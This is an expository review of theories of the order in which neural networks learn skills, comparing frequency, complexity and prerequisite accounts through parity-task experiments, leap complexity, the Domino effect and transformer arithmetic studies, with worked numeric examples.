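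Evidence from how models represent facts supports this reply. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examines how well a simple linear map from subject to object captures OLMo models' internal representation of a relation. The quality of the map correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object occurred together, but only at 0.66 with how often the subject occurred and 0.59 with how often the object did. A model learns to link France with Paris from texts that mention both, not from every text that mentions France.

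Even a count of the pair can mislead if it covers only one language. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that the model correctly recalled some facts in Catalan and other languages where those facts were rare, mainly because their English counterparts were common. This transfer was limited and mostly involved names. Where it happened, counting only the Catalan text would have missed most of the relevant training examples.

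The mismatch is larger for more abstract skills. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) compares how common the words in a concept's name are with when models learn to connect the name to the concept. "Active voice" consists of very common words, but models learned the concept later than the word counts predicted. They learned "modularize longer proofs with explicit lemmas" far earlier than predicted. The paper calls name frequency a coarse proxy, since "active" and "voice" mostly occur in text unrelated to grammar. These exceptions may therefore result from a poor measure of frequency rather than a flaw in the frequency account.

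To count computations in ordinary text, someone has to work out which computation each example requires. Researchers can keep the frequency account testable by fixing these counts before they look at the learning order, as in the Pythia study. If they instead inferred that a computation was rare because the skill that uses it was learned late, no result could contradict the account.

### Components that are common because other skills use them

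The other difficulty is that being a component of other tasks makes a skill more frequent. Suppose 20 composite tasks all require capitalising letters, each task appears in 1 example in 1,000, and no example contains two of them. These tasks alone require capitalisation in 20 examples in 1,000. Both accounts then predict that the model will learn capitalisation before any of the 20 tasks, the frequency account because capitalisation is more common and the prerequisite account because the tasks depend on it.

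The same overlap occurs whenever every example that requires a composite skill B also requires its component A. A is then at least as frequent as B when researchers count computations. Counting this way addressed the first difficulty, but here it makes the two explanations harder to tell apart. The orders they predict can differ if the model learns B by a direct route that does not use A. They can also differ if researchers instead count how often each task appears as a question in its own right, since a composite task can then be more frequent than its component.

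Theories of the loss curve also assume that higher-level skills are rarer. Wang and colleagues suppose that at each level of composition, the number of patterns in language grows by a constant factor and the frequency of each pattern falls by a constant factor. Minniti and colleagues similarly assume that broadly useful routines, such as identifying a noun phrase, sit near the bottom, and that rare skills, such as debugging an off-by-one error in a loop, sit higher up. Under these assumptions, sorting skills by frequency gives much the same list as sorting them by level. The power law in the loss follows whether the network has to learn a skill's components first or simply learns common skills first, so it isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

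Independent parity tasks already produce the staggered order, but that doesn't make dependence superfluous, because the two accounts differ about what should happen when the frequency of a component changes. Suppose two composite skills are equally hard and equally frequent, but the component of one is common in the rest of the training data and the component of the other is rare there. The pure frequency account predicts that the model will learn both composites at the same time. If having the component makes a composite easier to learn, the model should learn the composite with the common component sooner.

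## Complexity as the explanation, and complexity relative to what is already known

Suppose a network trains on two parity tasks that come up equally often. Each input has 32 random bits. One task is to compute the parity of three of them, and the other is to compute the parity of six. The frequency account predicts that the network will learn both tasks at the same time. The complexity account predicts that it will learn the three-bit task first, because there are 4,960 ways to choose three bits out of 32 but 906,192 ways to choose six.

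In the pure form of this account, each skill has its own complexity, which someone could work out before training. A model then learns equally frequent skills from simplest to most complex, whatever else is in the training data. The tendency to learn simple functions first is known as simplicity bias.

They also use that name for a different tendency, which concerns the function a network has learned by the end of training. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes research on networks with random weights that happen to fit the training data perfectly. Training is most likely to find the functions that such networks compute most often. This bias could exist even if networks reached their final function without passing through simpler ones, so it is weak evidence about learning order.

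If "simple" just means "quick to learn", the complexity account is true by definition and explains nothing. Its defenders therefore need a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on learning times, and the choice matters because reasonable measures disagree. For example, "multiply the first ten bits" is shorter to write down than an arbitrary table of answers for the eight combinations of three bits, so the product is simpler by length of description. But the table is simpler by number of relevant bits, and a network trained on examples learns it far more easily.

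### From single words to longer sequences

The length of a word sequence is one measure that meets this requirement. The crudest way to predict "tea" in "she poured a cup of tea" is from how common the word is in the training text. It is better to use how often "tea" follows "of", and better still to use how often it follows "poured a cup of". These are one-word, two-word and five-word statistics, usually called n-gram probabilities, where n is the number of words in the sequence.

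*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares such statistics with the predictions of 1,418 saved models and checkpoints. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion weights. Most were transformers, and the rest used the Mamba or RWKV design. The test sentences did not occur in any model's training text.

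In all three designs (transformer, Mamba and RWKV), the models' predictions came to resemble one-word statistics first, then two-word statistics, and so on up to five. As the predictions grew closer to the statistics of longer sequences, they moved away from those of shorter ones. Models of different designs that trained on the same text in the same order also made very similar predictions, with a correlation of at least 0.93 from step 80 onwards. This suggests that the progression comes from the task of predicting text and not from something particular to transformers, although the Mamba and RWKV models were small and trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

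The researchers then combined a word's frequency, its five-word probability and its closeness in meaning to the preceding words to predict each model's output. Early in training, the influence of frequency rose sharply, while that of five-word probability stayed flat or dipped slightly below zero. Later, the influence of frequency fell and that of five-word probability rose, until both levelled off. The three quantities explained the most variation in the models' predictions, up to 98%, early in training, when a model does little more than reproduce word frequencies. That share then fell but stayed above half, even in the largest models.

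The complexity account predicts this order, but so do the other two accounts. Longer sequences are also rarer than single words, and they may be easier to learn once a model has learned the shorter sequences inside them. The evidence is also correlational, since a model whose predictions resemble five-word statistics may not be computing those statistics.

### Plateaus and the number of units

Another measure of a solution's complexity is the smallest number of units that can express it, a definition used in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026). Depending on the network, a unit is a neuron or an attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. This number depends on the network's design but not on when the network learns anything.

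Their theory explains why the loss often plateaus, drops, and then plateaus again. If two neurons have identical weights, training changes both in the same way, so they stay identical and act as one. A network with 100 neurons can therefore behave like a much smaller one. Once it finds the best solution available to the smaller network, the loss hardly slopes in any direction and progress almost stops. Such a point is called a saddle if there is still a way down from it. The network leaves the saddle by bringing another neuron into use, and the loss drops until the network reaches the next saddle.

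Units come into use one at a time in some networks because stronger units grow faster. In the simplest example, a unit's strength v grows at the rate v². If one unit starts at 0.02 and another at 0.01, then by time 49 the first has reached 1 while the second is still below 0.02. The first unit's advantage has grown from twofold to about fiftyfold, and the network behaves as if it had a single unit.

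In linear networks, whose neurons only add up weighted inputs, the delay has a different source. These networks learn patterns in the data faster when the patterns are more strongly correlated with the answers. When Zhang and colleagues made all the patterns equally strong, every plateau except the first disappeared.

That result limits how far the theory supports the pure complexity account. Each pattern takes one unit, so all are equally complex, and the network learns them in order of their strength in the data. Frequency is one thing that can make a pattern strong. The theory explains why a network's overall solution grows more complex in small steps, but a skill's own complexity need not determine when the network learns it.

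The theory also has narrower support than the paper's title suggests. The account of saddles applies to deep networks, but the analysis of how training moves between saddles covers only certain two-layer networks. Many deep networks behaved similarly in simulations. Networks that start with large random weights generally do not follow this pattern, and networks with some common types of neuron probably don't either.

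### The same product, with and without easier terms

Both measures treat complexity as something that a solution has by itself. A pair of functions shows why this is not enough. Write each bit as +1 or −1, as before, and compare

f = x₁x₂x₃ and g = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) uses this pair to motivate its analysis. The three relevant bits are hidden among d inputs, and the only training signal is the function's final value. Both functions depend on the same bits and contain the same three-bit product, but g is more complex when measured by formula length. The pure account therefore gives no reason to expect a network to learn the product sooner as part of g than on its own.

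The staircase sums described earlier suggest that networks learn a long product much sooner when they can build it from shorter ones. In an experiment with 30 input bits in *The staircase property*, a five-layer network learned the ten-term sum almost perfectly, but with the same settings it made no measurable progress on the ten-bit product alone. The network trained on the sum learned x₁ first, then x₁x₂, and so on up to the ten-bit product.

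The reason is that the training signal for each weight depends on the other weights. A neuron with 100 input bits typically starts with random weights of about 1/√100 = 0.1. When the target is x₁x₂x₃, increasing the weight on x₁ helps only to the extent that the neuron already responds to x₂ and x₃. The push on that weight is therefore proportional to the product of the other two weights, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Each training example also pushes the weights roughly at random, and a signal a hundred times weaker needs about 10,000 times as many examples to stand out from this noise.

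When the target is g, the term x₁ pushes on its own weight at full strength, because no other weight is involved. Once that weight has grown to about 1, the term x₁x₂ pushes on the weight of x₂ at nearly full strength, up from about 0.1. After the second weight has grown, the term x₁x₂x₃ does the same for the weight of x₃. The network still learns the three-bit product, but it needs to find only one new bit at a time.

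### Leap complexity

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turn this into a measure that they call the leap. Write the target as a sum of products and let S₁, …, Sₘ be the sets of bits in those products. Put the sets in some order, and count how many bits in each have not appeared in an earlier one. The largest of these counts is the hardest step in that order. The leap is the hardest step in the best possible order:

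Leap = min over orders of maxᵢ |Sᵢ \ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ₋₁)|.

For g the counts are 1, 1 and 1, so its leap is 1. f has a single step of three bits, so its leap is 3. The function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 2. The easier terms do not have to form a single chain. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has a leap of 1 because the network has already found all four bits by the time it reaches the last product.

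Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a function with a leap of L takes about d^(L−1) training steps to learn, or about d steps if L is 1. The table applies this estimate to a product of six bits, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

| Target | Leap | Training steps | With d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-bit product alone | 6 | d⁵ | 10 billion |
| Six-bit product plus x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
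| Six-bit product plus every shorter product in the staircase | 1 | d | 100 |

One of their simulations clearly separates the effect of the leap from that of a function's own complexity. The inputs had d = 100 bits, and the target was the sum of x₁ and the products of the first five, the first nine and the first 14 bits. In that order, the terms add one, four, four and five new bits. The network learned them in the same order, with plateaus in between, in about d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps. The nine-bit product took about as long as the five-bit one because each added four bits to those the network had already found. On its own, a nine-bit product should take about d⁸ steps, or 10 quadrillion.

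The theorems cover fewer cases than this simulation might suggest. The 2021 result applies to an unusual, sparsely connected network that trains one layer at a time. The 2022 paper covers two-layer networks in a particular mathematical limit. It shows that a leap of 1 is necessary for learning from a number of examples proportional to d, and sufficient except in rare cases, such as some functions whose symmetries cancel the signal.

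The 2023 conjecture concerns ordinary fully connected networks that train on each example once, and targets that depend on only a few of the inputs. Abbe and colleagues prove a version for two-layer networks and targets built from products, each of which contains the previous one. In their proof, the inputs are normally distributed numbers instead of bits, and the two layers train one after the other, with limits on how large the weights can grow. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) still treated the general statement as a conjecture.

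The leap also depends on how the network is trained. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) explains that a closely related measure sets the number of examples needed when training uses each example once and minimises squared error. Reusing examples or changing the loss can make some functions much easier to learn. *The Generative Leap* (2025) defines a corresponding measure for a wider class of methods and shows that it is never larger than the original leap. A skill's complexity therefore depends on the training method as well as on what the network has already learned.

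### Teaching the components as separate tasks

The terms of a staircase are parts of a single answer, so every training example carries information about all of them. In language, component skills usually appear in examples of their own. To adapt the opening example to this case, suppose the network has already learned two three-bit parity tasks whose bits together make up the six bits of the harder task. The parity of all six bits is then the parity of the two answers.

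If the network can use those answers as two further inputs, it has 34 inputs and needs to find the right pair among them. There are 561 pairs, compared with 906,192 sets of six bits. Even if we add the 4,960 possibilities for each of the two easier tasks, the total is 10,481. These numbers count possible solutions, not training steps, since networks do not try sets of bits one by one. But they show how much a learned component can reduce the number of possible solutions, even though the task itself stays the same.

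*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) introduces a task called compositional multitask sparse parity to test whether networks benefit in this way. As in the earlier task with 500 independent parities, control bits at the start of each input indicate which computation to perform, but in the new task several control bits can be on at once.

The main experiment used four control bits and 64 random task bits. Each control bit had its own non-overlapping set of four task bits. If one control bit was on, the answer was the parity of its four task bits. If all four were on, the answer was the parity of all 16. For example, if the four separate answers for an input are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the answer to the composite task is 1 because an odd number of them are 1.

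The experimenters trained 40 small networks, each with two hidden layers, on equal numbers of examples of the four component tasks and the composite. They trained another 40 on the composite alone.

| Training data | Share of composite examples | Networks that learned the composite within 2 billion examples |
|---|---|---|
| Four component tasks and the composite | 20% | 27 of 40 |
| Composite only | 100% | 0 of 40 |

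Most of the 27 successful networks needed at most 200 million examples, of which about 40 million were composite. The other group saw up to 2 billion composite examples and learned nothing useful from them. It also trained for more steps, because its batches contained 2,000 examples instead of 10,000.

Neither complexity nor frequency alone can explain this result. The composite task was the parity of the same 16 bits in both groups, so its own complexity did not change. It was also five times as common in the training data of the group that failed. The frequency account still fails if we count computations instead of tasks. Every composite example requires all four component parities, so each parity was needed in every example of the composite-only data, compared with 40% of the examples in the mixed data.

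The experiment comes close to showing that the components are strictly necessary for learning the composite, given these networks and this amount of training. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, so, unsurprisingly, none of the networks found the right set directly. The components were not sufficient, since 13 of the 40 networks that had them still failed to learn the composite.

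How the components help is less certain. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer computes the four component parities and the second combines them, which would reduce the composite to a four-bit parity. Networks with one hidden layer support this suggestion, since they learned the composite much more slowly and 19 of 40 succeeded. But even these networks did better than those trained on the composite alone. They have no second hidden layer to combine the four parities, so the component tasks must help them in some other way. Training on those tasks may, for example, help the network identify which 16 of the 64 bits matter. The components would then be facilitating skills even if the trained network never used their answers to do the composite.

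Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that in many domains developers can train a specialised model on data from that domain alone. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, do not need to train their models on a broad collection of text first.

### Multi-step reasoning in transformers

Similar results exist for tasks that look more like reasoning. For example, if a text says that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, a model asked what day John plays has to combine those two facts with one it must already know, that a quarterback plays football. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies an abstract version of this task in which the model alternates k times between a rule given in the text and a rule it has to learn.

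A transformer with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of k can carry out this task, but learning to do so can be hard. The researchers prove that if the training data contain only k-step problems, any learner in a broad class needs a number of examples or a running time that grows exponentially with k. The class consists of methods that learn from averages over the data, a standard way to model gradient descent. If the data also include problems with one, two, four and more steps, a simplified transformer can learn the task in a time that grows only polynomially with k. This works even if easy and hard problems are mixed together from the start instead of presented in order.

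Intermediate results can also reduce complexity without being stored in the weights. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) measures the difficulty of a task by how many tokens a model must consider together to get any information about the answer. In one task, the input lists the links of a network of points, which form either one ring of 2n points or two rings of n points each, and the model must decide whether two points are connected. Fewer than n links give no information about the answer. A model with 10 million weights failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once n reached 7.

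Training on worked solutions made such tasks learnable, because each written step depends on only a few earlier tokens. The researchers prove a theorem for one version of the task which implies that giving the model space to write without teaching it what to write should not help. The content of the intermediate steps matters here, not just the extra computation they allow.

### What remains of the dispute

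Let C(B) be the complexity of skill B to an untrained network, and let the conditional complexity C(B | A) be its complexity once the network has learned A. The pure complexity account orders skills by C(B). The prerequisite account, stated in these terms, holds that C(B | A) is much smaller than C(B) for the right A. If the available training is enough to learn a skill of complexity C(B | A) but not one of complexity C(B), then A is a strict prerequisite of B.

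Minniti and colleagues define the complexity of a new computation for gradient descent as d/s, where d is how much progress the network must make before the computation is reliable, and s is how effectively the relevant examples push the weights towards it. Both can change when the network learns something else. To predict what the network will learn next, they weigh complexity against demand.

A skill's own complexity still matters. At the start of training there is nothing to build on, so C(B) determines how hard the first skills are. Later skills also differ in how much they add to what the network has already learned. In the simulation with 14 relevant bits, a step that added five bits took far longer than one that added four, although in both cases the network had learned everything that came before.

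The remaining dispute is about how much smaller C(B | A) is than C(B) for the skills that language models actually learn. Parity makes the difference as large as possible because a partly right solution does not lower the loss. For many language skills, a partly right solution does lower it. A model learning to turn "run" into "RUNNING", for example, lowers its loss when it gets the first three letters right, so examples of the composite task may contain their own easier terms, as g does. The model could then learn the task directly, and withholding the component tasks would delay it only slightly.

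Researchers can calculate the leap for parity from the definition of the task, but nobody can yet do this for "explain a joke" or "find the bug in this program". Inferring that such a skill has high conditional complexity because models learn it late would be circular, which is the problem the pure account had to avoid. Researchers can instead train models with and without the supposed component and measure the difference.

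Researchers could run the same test on word sequences with an artificial language. If every word in it were equally common, and every pair of words too, only three-word patterns would help predict the next word. This would be like training on x₁x₂x₃ alone. If sequence length alone determines when a model learns a pattern, the model should learn these patterns as quickly as equally frequent and informative three-word patterns in a language where single words and pairs are also informative. If learning shorter patterns helps a model learn longer ones, it should learn the three-word patterns more slowly in the language without informative shorter patterns.

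## When frequency and prerequisites point in different directions

A network can start learning one skill as soon as it finishes another. Liu and colleagues call this the Domino effect in *Physics of Skill Learning*. They produced it in two ways, both with parity tasks on 32-bit strings.

One set-up used the pair of unrelated tasks described earlier, in which one parity came up ten times as often as the other. The two are equally hard, so frequency determines which one the network learns first. In the other set-up, three tasks came up equally often: the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four bits. The four-bit answer is the parity of the two-bit answers. The network began to improve on the four-bit task right after it reached perfect accuracy on both two-bit tasks.

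That late start doesn't prove dependence, because a four-bit parity is harder than a two-bit one and would be learned later anyway. Liu and colleagues swapped it for the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is equally hard and frequent but shares no bits with the other tasks. The network learned this replacement much later than the original, so the two-bit tasks must have helped with the original. The comparison doesn't show how they helped. The network may have combined their answers, or it may only have learned from them which four bits matter.

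### Why a rare skill waits for a common one

A rare task can also wait for a common one that is unrelated to it. Liu and colleagues trace this wait to the optimisation algorithm. The clearest case is sign descent, which moves every weight by the same fixed amount and takes only the direction from the gradient. If a common task's gradient is ten times as large as a rare task's, it determines the direction for almost all the weights. The network makes progress on the rare task only once it has nearly learned the common one and the common task's gradient has shrunk.

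The researchers describe this as competition for a limited resource. Let uᵢ be the part of skill i that the network still lacks, which falls from 1 to 0. Leaving out a constant for wasted movement, uᵢ falls at the rate

η pᵢuᵢ / (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …),

where pᵢ is the skill's frequency and η sets the overall speed. With frequencies of 1 and 0.1, the common skill starts with 91% of the progress. The equation also implies that u₁ = u₂¹⁰, so when the network has learned 20% of the rare skill, it has already learned 89% of the common one. The rates for the two skills always add up to η, so learning both takes a time of 2/η however rare the second skill is. The network has most of the common skill after about half that time. This is why the rare task took about twice as long as the common one, and not ten times as long.

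The Domino model describes the extreme case, where each skill is far more frequent than the next and no movement is wasted. The network then learns strictly one skill at a time, and each takes the same time t₀. Three skills with frequencies of 1, 1/100 and 1/10,000 are fully learned at t₀, 2t₀ and 3t₀. If learning time were inversely proportional to frequency, as the quantization model assumes, they would be fully learned at t₀, 100t₀ and 10,000t₀.

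Ordinary training falls somewhere between these two cases. In simulations with two independent skills, the ratio of their learning times grew in proportion to the ratio of their frequencies under plain gradient descent. Under Adam it grew more slowly than the frequency ratio, and under sign descent it levelled off at two. The loss curves fit this too. When a task's frequency is proportional to its rank to the power −1.4, as in the experiment with 500 parity tasks described earlier, the quantization model predicts that excess loss shrinks as training time to the power −0.29, and the Domino model predicts −0.4. Across a range of frequency distributions, the best Adam settings mostly gave exponents between the two predictions.

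Newer optimisation algorithms also change the delay in learning rare facts. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) compares several algorithms on facts that occur with very unequal frequency. With Muon, the network was strong on rare facts after 2,000 steps and had almost finished learning them by 5,000, while with Adam a gap between common and rare facts persisted. A formula for predicting learning time from frequency therefore holds for at most one algorithm.

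Another experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how much of the delay can come from sharing weights. A network received two numbers, x and y, and had to output their squares, but y was zero in 99% of the examples. In almost all of 100 runs, learning to square y took at least twice as long as learning to square x. The researchers then split the network into two halves with no connections between them. Nonzero values of y were as rare as before, but in most runs the network now learned both squares in about the same time.

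When an experimenter removes the earlier task from training, the model should learn the later task faster if the two tasks only compete for weights, but more slowly if the later task builds on the earlier one.

### One rule for demand and conditional complexity

To make their equation reproduce the slow start of the parity of bits 5 to 8, Liu and colleagues had to enter its frequency as 0.0045, although its true value was 1. In the equation, a hard task behaves like a rare one. Minniti and colleagues derive a rule that treats the two kinds of difficulty separately. For plain gradient descent, the argument runs as follows:

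1. Each training step moves the weights by η, now the learning rate, times the average push from all examples.
2. Some direction in weight space would build a computation q that the network lacks. A share p of the examples, the demand for q, require it, and they push in this direction with an average strength s. The theory assumes that the other examples contribute nothing on average.
3. Each step therefore moves the weights a distance of ηps towards q.
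4. If the weights must travel a distance d before q works reliably, the network needs d/(ηps) steps.

The ratio d/s is the conditional complexity of q, written κ (kappa). The learning rate is the same for every computation, so the time to acquire q is

T ∝ κ / p.

A computation that is three times as hard as another but six times as much in demand takes half as long to learn.

The rule would reduce to the pure frequency account if κ were the same for every computation, and to the pure complexity account if demand were equal across computations and κ never changed. Prerequisites enter the rule because a computation's κ can change as the network learns other things.

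One computation is a facilitating skill for another if acquiring it greatly lowers the other's κ. For strict prerequisites, Minniti and colleagues add a frontier, the set of computations that the network lacks but whose strict prerequisites it already has. The network next acquires the computation on the frontier with the highest p/κ, so it can't acquire even a very frequent computation before that computation's strict prerequisites. Liu and colleagues simulated a chain of three skills in which the rarest came first and the most frequent came last. They had built the dependence into the equations, so the simulation illustrates the idea but is not evidence that real networks behave this way.

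κ is hard to measure independently of learning times, so the easiest way to test the rule is to keep the tasks the same and change only their frequencies.

### A worked example with two parents and a child

Suppose a child task C combines the answers to two parent tasks, A and B. The network can learn C from its parents' answers or directly from the input. As with parities that add up to a larger parity, examples of C alone give no useful signal about A or B. The rest of the training data is unrelated to these tasks, so only the parents' own examples help teach them. The numbers are invented, and times are in thousands of steps, with units chosen so that T = κ/p.

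| Computation | κ | Share of examples, mix 1 | Time, mix 1 | Share of examples, mix 2 | Time, mix 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 30% | 20 | 3% | 200 |
| B | 6 | 20% | 30 | 2% | 300 |
| C from A and B | 3 | 10% | 30 after both parents | 50% | 6 after both parents |
| C directly | 60 | 10% | 600 | 50% | 120 |

In the first mix, the network learns both parent tasks, A and B, in 30,000 steps and needs another 30,000 to learn C, so the order is A, B, C. Learning C directly would have taken ten times as long. In the second mix, learning C directly takes 120,000 steps, and the network does this long before it learns either parent. The order is now C, A, B, although the tasks and their complexities are the same.

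The child is learned before a parent when the ratio of its frequency to the parent's exceeds the ratio of their complexities, with the child's complexity measured along the direct route. For C and A, the complexity ratio is 60/6, so C must be more than 10 times as frequent as A. If the direct route would take more training than is feasible, C stays off the frontier until the network has learned both parents, and no change in frequency can reverse the order.

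### Parent-first and child-first learning

Minniti and colleagues tested this with a set of artificial tasks they call hierarchical sparse parity. The tasks form trees, and each has its own pair of bits. For a task at the top of a tree, the answer is the parity of its pair. Every other task combines its parent's answer with the parity of its own pair using NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. If the tasks added parities instead, each chain would reduce to one large parity and the order of the steps would not matter. The network receives the bits and a label for the task, but no information about the trees.

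When tasks have no parents or children, frequency predicts the order fairly well. The earlier experiment with 64 unrelated tasks gave a correlation of −0.80, and two repeats with new starting weights gave −0.77 and −0.71. In two more runs, the researchers reassigned the frequencies among the tasks and got correlations of −0.71 and −0.63. This rules out the possibility that the common tasks just happened to be easy.

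The main experiment used 48 tasks on two levels, 32 of them child tasks. The researchers varied only how often the child tasks appeared relative to their parents, and trained three networks at each setting.

| Child frequency ÷ parent frequency | Pairs in which the network learned the child first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 of 96 |
| 2 | 7 of 96 |
| 5 | 73 of 96 |

If the rule held exactly, this would mean that most children were between two and five times as hard to learn directly as their parents. That is a small difference compared with the result in *On the creation of narrow AI*, where none of Michaud and colleagues' 40 networks learned a 16-bit parity without its component tasks. NAND explains much of the gap, because whenever a child's own parity is 0, the answer is 1 whatever the parent's answer is. A network that has found only the child's own pair of bits therefore already does better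 than chance, while a network that has found only part of a 16-bit parity does not.

The reversal implies that a network can learn the same tasks either through their parts or directly, and that the training data influence which route it takes. The evidence for the direct route is the loss curves mentioned earlier. At the ratio of 5, assuming that the network learned each task separately predicted the loss with an error of 0.070 bits, while assuming that a child needs its parent gave an error of 0.136 bits.

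The parent-first result is weaker evidence that models learn a child through its parents. A parent has two relevant bits and a child has four, so the complexity account also predicts that parents come first when the frequencies are nearly equal. At the ratio of 1.1, both assumptions about the loss curve gave the same prediction. Frequency and a fixed complexity could therefore produce the whole table even if no parent helped a child. Changing the parent's frequency while keeping the child's the same would be a better test of whether parents help.

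A deeper hierarchy of 60 tasks supports the same conclusion. Acquisition time was almost exactly inversely proportional to frequency, which alone explained 91% of the variation. Including depth raised this to 93%, and each level added about 14% to the learning time. A task three levels down would take about one and a half times as long as an equally frequent task at the top. Minniti and colleagues call this a soft cost of depth and say it is not evidence of strict prerequisites.

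The number of tasks that share a parent may also affect which route the network takes. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analyses networks in which several pathways could solve the same task. The pathways compete during training, and those that serve more tasks learn faster, so the network tends to learn shared solutions. A skill that 20 others can use should therefore be harder to bypass than the parents in the two-level experiment, which had only two children each on average.

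### When the dependency runs backwards

Addition shows that the frontier need not follow the order in which a person would do the task. *Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers below 1,000. Every example includes all the digits of the answer, so frequency can't explain why one digit is learned before another. The school method starts with the units, because each column needs the carry from the column to its right. The transformers learned the thousands digit first and worked down to the units, even when they had to write the answer with the units first.

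To test whether the lower digits depended on the higher ones, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. After hundreds of thousands of steps, accuracy on most of the lower digits was still near chance. Because the random digits might have disrupted training, the researchers also trained with the correct answers but ignored the loss on the thousands digit. Error on the other three digits remained at about 90%, the rate expected from guessing.

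The likely reason is that a single input digit doesn't help predict the sum's digit in the same column without some information about the carries. If one of two numbers ends in 7 and the other is unknown, the sum is equally likely to end in any digit. If the units column carried a one, however, the sum must end in a digit from 0 to 6. A network that has learned the higher digits has had to learn something about carries, which helps it predict the digit in the column below. Zhao and colleagues show that the model's predictions pick up these correlations as the loss drops, but they did not identify the carry inside the network.

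The thousands digit is nearly a strict prerequisite here, though it comes last in the textbook decomposition. A researcher who derived the prerequisites from the definition of the task would have put them in the reverse order.

### Recovering the computations from a training run

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the tasks' components in advance. Minniti and colleagues also tried to recover the components from the checkpoints of a transformer with about 29,000 weights, which learned from 300 examples to turn digits into English number names, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". The researchers measured how much each stretch of training helped with each output word, then grouped words that benefited at the same times.

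The most detailed grouping gave 22 candidate computations. The transformer acquired the less frequent ones later, and the rank correlation between acquisition time and demand divided by complexity was −0.77. Two coarser groupings gave −0.78 and −0.74. These correlations agree with the rule, but the measure of complexity was only the number of groups of weights that changed substantially as the transformer acquired a computation. It does not measure how much easier a computation becomes to acquire once the transformer has acquired another. All three correlations also come from the same training run.

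The researchers then built a simpler model from 13 recovered computations. It chose the same word as the transformer 84.7% of the time, but got only 45.7% of complete number names right, compared with 70.3% for the transformer. Minniti and colleagues have not tested the framework on natural language or large language models, and they say it is unclear whether it extends to complex skills that develop gradually.

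### Three changes that separate the accounts

An experimenter can change the training data in three ways to separate the accounts. One is to replace some or all of a component's examples with unrelated text, leaving the composite's examples alone. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang and colleagues trained a standard transformer on 100,000 problems with one, two or four steps, and it learned the four-step problems, but a transformer trained only on four-step problems did not learn them. In their theoretical analysis, a layer of the network receives no training signal until the layer below has learned its part. The network therefore learns in order of difficulty even if all the problems are mixed together from the start, much as the frontier requires.

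*The Power of Power Law* reports that on multi-step arithmetic and other compositional tasks, training works better when skills appear with very unequal frequency than when they all appear equally often. If each skill's frequency affected only that skill, making the rare skills rarer should only have delayed them. Once the network has learned the common skills, they may help it learn the rest, but the advantage could also come from learning fewer things at a time.

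The second change is to make the composite more frequent, as in the two-level parity experiment. The third is to teach the component first and then give every model the same composite data. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a similar experiment with language models. Some models first trained on component skills and others on a comparable amount of composite examples. All of them then trained with reinforcement learning on the same set of about 90,000 composite problems. The models that started with the components did better at every amount of initial data. However, all the models were already pretrained, so the result concerns how models extend their skills, not the order in which they first acquire them.

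The table assumes that the optimisation algorithm and the rest of the data stay the same, and that the tasks do not compete for weights. "Pure complexity" means that only a skill's own complexity determines when the network learns it.

| Change | Pure frequency | Pure complexity | Prerequisite structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component made rarer | Component later, composite unchanged | No change | Component later, and composite later too unless the direct route is quicker |
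| Composite made more frequent | Composite sooner, possibly before the component | No change | Composite sooner, but before the component only if a direct route is feasible |
| Component taught first | Composite needs as much training as before | Composite needs as much training as before | Composite needs less training |

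## Why a composite skill can appear late and suddenly

Suppose a model can turn "run" into "running" and put words into capitals, each with 80% accuracy. If it produces "RUNNING" by doing one and then the other, and errors in the two steps are independent, it will be right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. If a skill counts as acquired at 80% accuracy, the model has acquired both components but not the composite. The composite will reach 80% later, even if learning the components doesn't make anything else easier to learn.

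A composite can also come late because the model has to learn how to combine the components, or because gradient descent can hardly find the composite until the model has learned the components. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter can train a model to near-perfect accuracy on the components without any practice at the composite. If multiplication is the whole explanation, the model can do the composite immediately. If combining also has to be learned, the model fails until it practises. If the components make the composite easier to learn, the model needs less practice than one without them.

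### Multiplying accuracies

If we again assume that errors are independent, a composite skill with k components, each with accuracy a, has accuracy aᵏ. The table applies this formula to invented component accuracies.

| Tokens read (billions) | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each component | 10% | 30% | 60% | 80% | 92% | 98% |
| Composite of two | 1% | 9% | 36% | 64% | 85% | 96% |
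| Composite of five | 0% | 0% | 8% | 33% | 66% | 90% |

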